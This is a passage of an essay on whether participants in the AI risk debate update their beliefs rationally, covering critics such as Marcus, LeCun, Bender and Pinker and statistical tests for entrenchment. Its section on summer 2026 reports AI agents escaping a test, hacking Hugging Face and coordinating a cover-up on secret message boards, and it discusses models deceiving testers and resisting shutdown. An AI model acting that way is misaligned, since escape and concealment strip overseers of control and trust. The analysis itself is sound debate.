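In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar and not the philosopher of the same name, draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concludes that the book's central claims are false. The group had sought converts for months before the flood was due. Martin had reported messages in April telling her to spread the news, one of her followers had written to magazines, and the group was planning a book. Afterwards Martin recanted, and the group dissolved and stopped seeking converts.

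Some of the book's evidence depended on double standards. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, but the psychologists still treated the period as one with little recruiting. When Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on December 18, the psychologists presented it as a vigorous attempt at conversion.

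The researchers had also interfered. Riecken, a psychologist, let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he pretended to be struggling with his faith and asked for help from Charles Laughead, a physician who had lost his job over the prophecy. Laughead tried to comfort him, saying that he had given up almost everything and "I can't afford to doubt." The remark is a clear example of sunk cost reasoning, but Laughead made it in response to Riecken's pretense.

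Some of Kelly's evidence is more ambiguous than he suggests. Some of the most enthusiastic recruiting in the researchers' notes took place on December 18 and 19, after the saucers had first failed to arrive when expected, so a defender of the book could count it as a response to disappointment. The messages from April and the letters to magazines are harder to explain that way.

Later studies of other groups mostly did not find what the book described. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group found no burst of recruiting after its prophecy failed. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced recruiting, and a study of a Baha'i group found that its members lost conviction. Kelly also rechecked five cases that an influential review had cited as groups that survived a failed prophecy. Two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and nobody could verify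 what happened to another. He thinks scholars overestimated how often groups survive because the survivors are easier to find.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026) defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, a reply to a New Yorker article that drew on the affair. They point out that thousands of experiments have tested dissonance since 1956, and that Festinger and his colleagues predicted stronger belief only under five conditions and never said it would last. In a 1975 experiment they cite, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed in his divinity more strongly. This is a good defence of the general theory, but it doesn't make the account of Martin's group more reliable.

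The historian Aaron Gulyas makes the other reply in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy. Both can be right, because Martin suggested that the promised ascent might have been spiritual and later conceded that nobody can predict exact dates, but she spent much of her later life channelling messages from Jesus and extraterrestrials.

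If Kelly is right, a group whose prophecy fails usually shrinks or breaks up, so a critic can't explain the alarmed camp's persistence as typical of doomsday groups. The camp's forecasts also never failed the way Martin's did, because she named a specific day. A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2030 thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive later, so a disappointing model in 2025 hardly contradicts that forecast.

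Martin's later life is a better warning, because she gave up the date but kept the worldview, as someone in the alarmed camp might after 2027. Her messages contained few other predictions that anyone could check, but the case for alarm includes several. Two are that capable systems will sometimes deceive the people who test them and will sometimes resist being shut down without having been trained to. Researchers can look for such behaviour in each new model, regardless of whether the predicted dates were right.

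## The record of the dismissive camp

Members of the dismissive camp have often said what AI could not do, and new models have proved many of those claims wrong. A sceptic can then reply that the new ability is harmless, which may be true. But if a sceptic moves from "it cannot" to "it does not matter" after every advance, no advance can count as evidence against their view.

### Errors about capability and errors about danger

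How much a failed claim should worry a sceptic depends on why she was calm. The two invented sceptics in the table start with almost the same credence that very capable AI will cause a catastrophe within 30 years.

| | Chance that very capable AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sceptic | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Second sceptic | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |

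Suppose very capable AI arrives next year. The first sceptic should then raise her estimate from 0.5 to 5 percent, while the second should say 0.5 percent, almost the same as before. If the first sceptic stays at 0.5 percent, she has replaced her old argument with the second sceptic's. She might have good reasons to do so, but she would need to give them.

Her mistake about progress is also some evidence about her judgement. If she dismissed both fast progress and danger because dramatic predictions usually fail, the same reasoning may have made her wrong about danger too. If she studied the two questions separately, her mistake is weaker evidence that she is wrong about danger.

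Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving fast and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. He thinks the sceptics' best arguments show, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. AI may speed up AI research less than believers expect, superintelligence may be uneven, and society may change more gradually. Since none of these arguments is conclusive, he thinks governments must allow for the possibility that the believers are right.

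A sceptic can accept all of this and still think catastrophe is unlikely, because none of it is about danger. Slower progress would reduce the danger only if people used the extra time well.

### Gary Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and logic of ordinary computer programs. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, made him the best-known critic of the idea that bigger networks and more data would be enough. The essay opens with a failed forecast by Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years.

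Three months later Marcus was arguing with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, while Marcus and his allies were more impressed by its blunders. For example, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he points out that GPT-4 could do the sum and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

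Marcus revised his views little. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

Marcus's short-range forecasts did better. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged his seven core predictions for 2024 almost exactly right, with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. He had predicted that several companies would catch up with GPT-4 and cut prices, and that models would keep inventing facts. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He also noted that no system had managed more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which runs to the end of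 2027.

Marcus graded his own predictions, and several were that something would not happen within a year, which is usually a safe prediction. His broader verdict has held up badly. He wrote at the end of 2025 that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns, but Williams dates the start of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic to October 2025.

Someone who suspects entrenchment would say that Gary Marcus changed his claim after publishing "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. Readers at the time could fairly have expected deep learning to stall, but Marcus later said the claim was only about AGI, which nobody has defined well enough to say when it has arrived. His defenders can answer that his main complaint was always reliability, and that leading systems now write and run programs and check proofs with software, which are symbolic tools of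 the kind he recommended. Researchers could measure how much credit he deserves by testing the same models with and without those tools.

Marcus belongs to the dismissive camp only on the question of extinction. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, that AI is already doing harm, and that staff at the leading companies sincerely fear it. He objects that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human, and he thinks the account in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is weak.

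The strength of Marcus's objection does not depend on whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. But the objection concerns only complete extinction. A system that killed a tenth of humanity would be consistent with it and still be a catastrophe by most people's standards. His older complaint about reliability also becomes more worrying as models improve, because an unreliable system that can act on its own does more damage than one that can only produce text.

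### Rodney Brooks grades himself

Marcus chose which forecasts to look back on, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, left himself less choice by publishing a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018. They cover self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He has graded them every New Year's Day since and plans to continue until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) begins with advice he once got from an admiral, that nothing is ever as good or as bad as it first seems.

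Brooks labels most predictions "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime". He wrote, for example, that nobody would build a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and later gave himself credit because large language models had taken off in 2023. A stricter judge might not have given him credit, since large language models are a product of deep learning.

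The fixed list stops Brooks from quietly moving a date, which is the main way a forecaster in either camp can avoid admitting an error. His record is still hard to interpret, because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2048 can be proved wrong before then but not confirmed. After eight years, someone who had said no earlier than 2035 would have the same clean record on that question.

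Brooks's view of AI danger is not on the list. In a 2014 essay, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". A critic could say that he grades himself on the subjects he knows best and leaves out the claim that matters most. But he has spent a career watching impressive demonstrations take decades to become dependable machines. That experience is relevant to any scenario in which AI quickly builds its own factories, though less relevant to software that can spread over the internet within hours.

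### Yann LeCun's rival design

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who says he isn't worried. Like Marcus, he thinks language models are the wrong design. In a 2022 interview he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. By the following year OpenAI's models were answering questions like that correctly.

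LeCun also offered a mathematical argument that language models are almost certain to fail at long tasks. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. If it has a probability *e* of going fatally wrong at each step, the chance that an answer of *n* steps contains no fatal mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.001, that chance is 37 percent for 1,000 steps and about 0.005 percent for 10,000.

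The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If it instead notices and repairs 99 percent of them, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001, and the chance of getting through 10,000 steps rises to about 90 percent. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly, which suggests that current systems recover from many errors, so the argument was valid but one of its premises was wrong.

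LeCun kept the conclusion and committed his career to it. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how a physical scene will change and use those predictions to plan. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes it as a $3 billion company. Its investors are betting that language models will not be enough, so LeCun would now have a lot to lose by deciding that they are.

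But he held the view long before the company existed, including at Meta while it was spending heavily on language models. Leaving a secure, senior job to test an unpopular idea is roughly what we would expect from someone who believes it for technical reasons, but also from someone who could not bear to see the rival design win.

LeCun's view of the danger rests on other grounds. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and is not necessarily connected to intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. The alarmed camp replies that instrumental convergence would lead a machine to seek power without any such urge. LeCun responds by proposing systems whose goals include limits they cannot break. If his company succeeds, it will produce machines that pursue goals and plan ahead, the kind the alarmed camp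 fears most, and those machines will test whether his safeguards work.

### Emily Bender and the stochastic parrot

In 2020 Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller asked readers to imagine a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns to predict their messages well enough to pose as one of them, though it has never seen anything they write about. Then a bear attacks one castaway, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to say. They put her question to GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless answers.

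A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the idea its famous name, calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of their paper was about other problems, including the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the internet, and readers' tendency to see a mind behind fluent writing. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, lost their jobs at Google in the dispute that followed. At that time, critics had a financial incentive to keep quiet.

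"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper Bender co-wrote, argued that a system trained only on text could not give useful advice to someone facing a bear. Today's models give sensible advice about bears. Bender has not softened her position, and in her 2026 writing she rejects even responsible use of AI. Williams considers the "stochastic parrot" label an example of irresponsible scepticism because it invites people to dismiss what the systems can do.

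An unfriendly reader could say that the claim used to be about performance, which the bear question could test, and is now about whether the word "understanding" applies, which no performance can settle. Bender could fairly reply that her argument was always about meaning and that the octopus was an illustration. Many current models learn from images and human feedback as well as text, so their success doesn't strictly refute a claim about text alone. Her complaints about energy, prejudice and gullible readers never depended on the models being weak.

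A claim that no behaviour can refute also can't be used to predict how a system will behave. Even if Bender is right that language models understand nothing, a model could still break into a hospital's computers if it had learned the right sequence of commands. Her argument is therefore a reason to doubt that AI has a mind, but not to think it is safe.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued against fears of AI catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book on human progress. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and doesn't imply a desire for power, and that engineers test their machines before handing over control. He also argued that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would be unlikely to misread an order for paperclips. Much of his later work argues that people expect disaster too readily, so he has a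 good deal of reputation at stake, although his standing in psychology and linguistics doesn't depend on AI.

By 2023 Pinker's tone was harsher. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored" from psychology, the history of technology and real AI. He complained that people who worry about extinction start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another.

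In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks debates reward quick put-downs and their outcome depends on who is in the audience. He suggested that any bet between them be on predictions they could check. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous and restated four arguments. Alexander replied in October.

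Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He wrote that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He conceded that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has a good argument that it will do so just before the human level. He also cited evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

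The evidence about AI models is weaker than it looks. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two abilities will rise together across generations, just as height and vocabulary do in children of different ages. Comparing models that used the same amount of computing power would be a fairer test of whether a single ability explains them all. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a single ability. If every new generation improves on most tasks, a system could become dangerous while remaining bad at some things. Pinker's point about experiments is better, because a smarter machine would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to run. That could slow an AI down a great deal, but it wouldn't prevent computer attacks, which don't require a laboratory.

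Alexander also attacked Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker expressed doubt in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that chatbots at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander concluded that Pinker was "just being stubborn".

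In November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI quietly infects the world's cities with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Alexander co-wrote that scenario. Pinker observes that its most likely year was then about six weeks away, although he concedes that the authors' median dates were later. He also notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another.

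*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, shows other parts of the dispute most clearly. Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". He thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a form of insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. Alexander argues that training can give a machine goals its builders never intended, because the machine may generalize wrongly or find a shortcut to its reward.

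Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Alexander's agreement is conditional, since he sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if safety research falls short. Pinker would make companies liable for harm, among other safeguards, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. They differ far less in practice than the words "preposterous" and "dishonorable" suggest.

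Pinker is right that nobody should read much into the difference between one in five and one in three. But calling a scenario preposterous also implies a probability, and leaving out the number makes the claim harder to check. If he said 1 in 1,000, readers could see that he and Alexander differ by a factor of at least 200, and the two could look for an observation that one of them thinks is much more likely than the other does.

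Pinker's 2018 case depended mostly on arguments about goals and engineering, and neither a correct sum nor a solution to Navier–Stokes shows that a machine wants power. This partly answers a critic who would say that he misjudged AI's progress three times and kept his conclusion each time. Williams, who has interviewed him, counts him among the responsible sceptics. In 2018 Pinker was probably closer to the second invented sceptic in the table than to the first, but his repeated doubts about progress suggest that he was also relying partly on machines being weak, and to that extent he should have become more worried as they improved.

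### Runaway agents in the summer of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the claims about goals and engineering more directly. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in late July that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. Outside investigators then found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack, and an attempted cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the episode was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover."

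In September an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the break-in shows the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

These agents did harm without an urge to dominate, so the absence of such an urge is less reassuring than Pinker and LeCun suggested. The idea that engineers test a machine before trusting it also looks weaker when the machine escapes from the test. However, the Hugging Face agents left tens of thousands of messages recording what they had done, which a system far cleverer than its makers would not do.

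Both readings fit what has happened so far, but they imply different outcomes later. If the problem is ordinary computer security, tighter permissions and better monitoring should make such incidents rarer even as models improve. If Cotra is right, more capable agents will get past better defences and hide their tracks. A drop in reported incidents could therefore mean either that agents had stopped escaping or that they were no longer being caught, and outside investigators would need access to the companies' own records to tell which.

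### Normal technology after an abnormal year

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had built an audience by exposing exaggerated claims about AI before they published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They distinguished between inventing new methods, building products and adopting those products, and expected adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

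A year and a half of very fast progress followed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. They still think people and institutions will set the pace, and they call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks.

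The progress in AI did little to challenge their view because its central claim was never that AI would stay weak. They published the distinction between invention and adoption before progress accelerated, so they did not make it up afterwards as an excuse. An unfriendly critic would say the theory is too hard to disprove, because they can count slow change as confirmation and explain rapid change in one industry by saying that industry was unusually easy to change.

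The AI industry is already a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic has adopted its own models for research quickly enough to speed up its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI companies are very unusual employers, with enthusiastic staff and no regulator to satisfy before they change how they work. That is true, but only AI companies, not hospitals or courts, would need to adopt the tools for AI research to accelerate.

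AI systems may behave dangerously before anyone adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test and had no customers. Slow adoption protects society best against the misuse of AI in hospitals, courts and banks, and much less against a system that acts from inside its developer's computers.

### Money that depends on manageable risk

The companies that build AI have far more at stake than any of these critics. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Much of this pays for data centres, and it makes sense only if the companies can keep selling more powerful systems. A long halt to development would leave them with expensive, underused data centres.

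Some people building AI don't think the risk is low. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and added that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic is planning on the assumption that somebody will find one in time.

A development team might also escalate its commitment in the strict sense. Engineers who have built a very powerful system might begin to suspect that they can't control it. Switching to a safer design could mean discarding two years of work and telling their managers why, so they might patch the system and carry on. Ordinary software teams often behave like this. Mark Keil and colleagues estimated in 2000, from a survey of auditors, that 30 to 40 percent of information systems projects escalated to some degree. Those projects mostly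 wasted money, and engineers who feared for their lives would have a much stronger reason to stop. But they would also have worked with the system every day for months, and people tend to grow fond of what is familiar.

The engineers would know about the warning signs before anyone outside the company. In the model by Kanodia and colleagues, a manager has the most reason to conceal a failure when he has information that outsiders lack.

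A company could release a dangerous system without any bias. Suppose a release would earn it $20 billion but carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company, worth $500 billion, and cost everyone else $5 trillion. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so the release is profitable. The expected loss to everyone else is $100 billion. Advice about sunk costs would not change that decision, and a law could make the company pay for the harm only up to the $500 billion it has.

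### Who pays for the argument

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". His posts got 173 million views. Attacks on AI safety groups rose sharply in the following weeks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling the movement a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left".

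Johnston traced much of the activity to people and groups with ties to the industry or the White House, including the anti-regulation fund Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz and another political group, Innovation Council Action. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the safety fears are industry hype.

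Johnston's method can show who posted most within his sample, but not that anyone directed them. He searched for particular attacks, so he was bound to find attackers, and a thread with 173 million views would provoke a reaction even if nobody organized one. The financial ties he describes are easier to establish than the coordination he suspects. He also runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against what it considers irresponsible behaviour by AI companies, so he has a side in the dispute too.

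The backlash's central charge is that safety warnings serve the companies, by advertising their products or by leading to rules that only large firms can satisfy. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He also cites a record of Amodei discussing the danger in 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. This is good evidence that Amodei's fears did not begin as a sales pitch. It doesn't show what effect they have now, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and also favour the rules that suit his company best.

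Johnston concedes that safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scrutiny as well. Marcus estimates that the people he calls doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. He thinks they have spent it badly, because none of the safety work they funded has solved the main problem, and their warnings have made OpenAI and Anthropic richer by convincing investors that the technology must be very powerful. He thinks helping those companies may prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

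A billion dollars over a decade or so is less than Amazon plans to spend in two days of 2026, though most of Amazon's money goes to buildings and machines rather than to persuading people. Marcus's claim that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone warns of extinction is harder to assess. He gives no example of an investment that a warning caused, and investors who had watched the models improve would have had reason enough to invest.

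## Signs that separate entrenchment from justified confidence

An entrenched person and a justifiably confident one can both publish the same estimate every year for fifteen years, so an observer needs other signs that are more common in one than in the other. The most useful signs depend on what a person wrote before the evidence arrived, so they are hard to apply to anyone who has never given a number, a date or a condition.

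### Estimates that drift

Dorst's argument about predictable polarization relied on the martingale property, which means that a rational person can expect to change her mind, but the changes she expects must average to zero.

Someone who is protecting an old position is likely to revise it in predictable steps, because she will concede as little as she can each time. Suppose new evidence should move her estimate from 10 to 50 percent at once, but she says 20 percent in January, 30 in June and 40 in December. Anyone who saw the first two revisions could have guessed the third.

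An observer can check for drift by listing a person's dated estimates of the same event. Three revisions in the same direction suggest slow updating, but if up and down are equally likely, they occur by chance one time in four (one in eight for three rises, plus one in eight for three falls). Among forty public figures with three revisions each, an observer should expect about ten such runs by chance. Six revisions in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

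The rule limits the average change in a person's credence, but a rise and a fall are often not equally likely. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She can be almost certain that her credence will rise, because the likely rise of one point balances the unlikely fall of 99.

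Another of his examples, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is closer to the AI debate. A woman in a boat is 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10 percent chance of killing her, so she puts her overall risk of death at 8 percent. She should expect to see no sign and to raise her estimate to 10 percent, although she will probably survive. If she jumps to 50 percent instead, her earlier figures were wrong. A sceptic who thinks very capable AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be dangerous is in the same position, and can become a little more worried with each new model without having made a mistake.

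A worried person can also lower her estimate year after year without being biased. Suppose she sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly across the decade. After one uneventful year, her estimate for the rest of the decade should be 18.4 percent, and after five it should be 11.1 percent. Her original estimate implies a 94 percent chance that she will lower it three years in a row.

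Predicted dates can drift too. If someone thinks a milestone has about a 7 percent chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median date will always be about ten years away. She can move it back by a year every year and still be consistent. But on her view, the chance of waiting at least thirty years was only one in eight, so if thirty years pass without the milestone, she should suspect that 7 percent was too high.

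Asking a person what she expects to think later is often a quicker way to detect entrenchment. Carlsmith describes someone who is 80 percent sure that a future model will be frighteningly clever. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if she met such a model and at 10 percent otherwise. Weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, these answers average 42 percent, so if she says 18 percent today, she hasn't fully accounted for evidence she already expects to see.

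The limit on how far the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project could expect to move follows from a general rule that Carlsmith gives. Under this rule, nobody should see more than a 1 in *x* chance that her credence will ever rise *x*-fold. If a sceptic puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 but would go to 1 percent once a leading scientific journal published the case for concern, she must think such a paper at most 1 percent likely. The limit applies equally to someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom, who should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent.

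Checking for drift misses the most stubborn people, because they never revise their estimates. It can also make an honest correction look bad. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He had given a 65 percent chance that the relevant systems would arrive, so his 5 percent implied only about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if they did. He realized he expected to be much more frightened than that once he faced such systems. He thinks a person who finds an old figure badly wrong should say "oops" and correct it fully at once, even if her earlier self would have thought so large a change very unlikely. Penalizing such corrections would reward people for making small, face-saving revisions.

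### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that accounts for the size of each revision, which counting directions ignores. The test is based on the idea that a rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something and growing more certain.

Suppose her credence starts at *p*₀ and moves through *p*₁ and *p*₂ to a final value *p*ₙ. The two quantities in the test are

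movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)

For a rational person, belief movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. In a single revision from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*), which averages to zero because the average value of *q* is *p*.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10 percent chance and doesn't change her forecasts until she learns the outcomes. Her uncertainty starts at 0.09 per event and ends at zero, so it falls by 0.90 in total, however many of the events happen. Each event that doesn't happen adds 0.1², or 0.01, to her movement, and each one that does adds 0.9², or 0.81.

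| Events that happened, out of ten | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Four | 3.30 | 0.90 |

If the events are independent and her 10 percent estimate is right, there is only about a 1 percent chance that four or more will happen, so a movement of 3.30 suggests that she was overconfident. The first row is unremarkable, because there is about a 35 percent chance that none of the ten will happen.

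Entrenchment can produce too little movement at first and too much later. Suppose someone starts at 60 percent, reads everything as support for her view, and rises in steps of five points to 95 percent. Her movement is 0.0175 and her uncertainty reduction is 0.1925, so she has become very sure without ever being surprised. Suppose she does this on ten questions and is right on six, as her starting figure implied. Learning the answer adds about 0.90 to her movement for each of the four questions she got wrong. Across all ten questions, her movement totals 3.80 and her uncertainty reduction totals 2.40.

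The test requires many forecasts. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only where total movement is at least 3, which would take about 34 forecasts of 10 percent or 12 forecasts of 50 percent. They applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found about 20 percent more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Ordinary forecasters therefore seem to change their minds too much, and someone who moves less than her colleagues may be better at forecasting.

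A result far from equality does not reveal a motive, either. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news sees weak evidence almost daily and strong evidence rarely. She could change her view too much after each product launch and too little after a major discovery, even if she had no stake in that view.

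The test's most serious weakness is that it doesn't detect when a person never looks at some of the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin explain that someone who ignores a piece of evidence behaves just like a rational person who never received it, so she still passes the test. A sceptic who reads no safety research can pass, and so can a safety researcher who reads no critics.

An observer also cannot use the test on one person's credence in an AI catastrophe while the question remains open. If she has said 20 percent for ten years, her movement and her uncertainty reduction are both zero, so she passes perfectly, however much or little evidence she has considered. If her credence has changed, the test is still hard to apply, because a rational person's movement equals her uncertainty reduction only on average over all the ways events might have gone, and an observer sees only one of them. A limit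 that Augenblick and Rabin derive for single questions implies that someone who starts at 20 percent would need a total movement of about 2.2, or more than 200 swings of ten points each, before an observer could call her irrational with 95 percent confidence. They also prove that no such limit exists for too little movement. In practice, the test is useful for a person's many short-range forecasts about AI, but a good result there shows only that she handles that kind of question well.

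### Conditions named in advance

A person whose confidence comes from evidence should be able to say what contrary evidence would look like. Lakatos (1970) writes in *Science as Successful Prediction* that the philosopher Karl Popper thought intellectual honesty meant specifying exactly when one would give up one's position. Exit targets apply this idea to projects, and cruxes apply it to disputes. An observer can look for such a statement, check when it was made, and see what the person did if the condition was met.

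People who never made such a statement can explain a failed prediction afterwards in many ways. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades, called these explanations belief system defences. His *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how often experts used them when their forecasts failed. For example, some experts predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They tended to argue later that they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup attempt in 1991 might have succeeded.

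The table gives invented examples of four of these defences from each AI camp.

| Defence | Alarmed camp | Dismissive camp |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only on timing | "I said an AI would cause a disaster by 2025. It will, only later." | "I said the AI bubble would burst by 2025. It will, only later." |
| It almost happened | "That runaway agent was one password away from the power grid." | "That company was one investor away from bankruptcy." |
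| The conditions weren't met | "I said disaster would follow if nobody passed safety laws, and then some states did." | "I said language models would stall, and these systems also use other software." |
| The right mistake | "It is better to warn too early than too late." | "It is better to resist hype than to spread panic." |

Tetlock recognized that any of these defences can be true. But experts who relied on them heavily after a failed forecast tended to keep their confidence, while those who didn't tended to lower it. Experts applied the "almost" defence unevenly. They were quick to see how a failed forecast might have come true, but those committed to a theory of history resisted suggestions that events that fitted it had nearly gone the other way. An observer can therefore ask someone who says she was almost right to name one of her successful forecasts that nearly failed.

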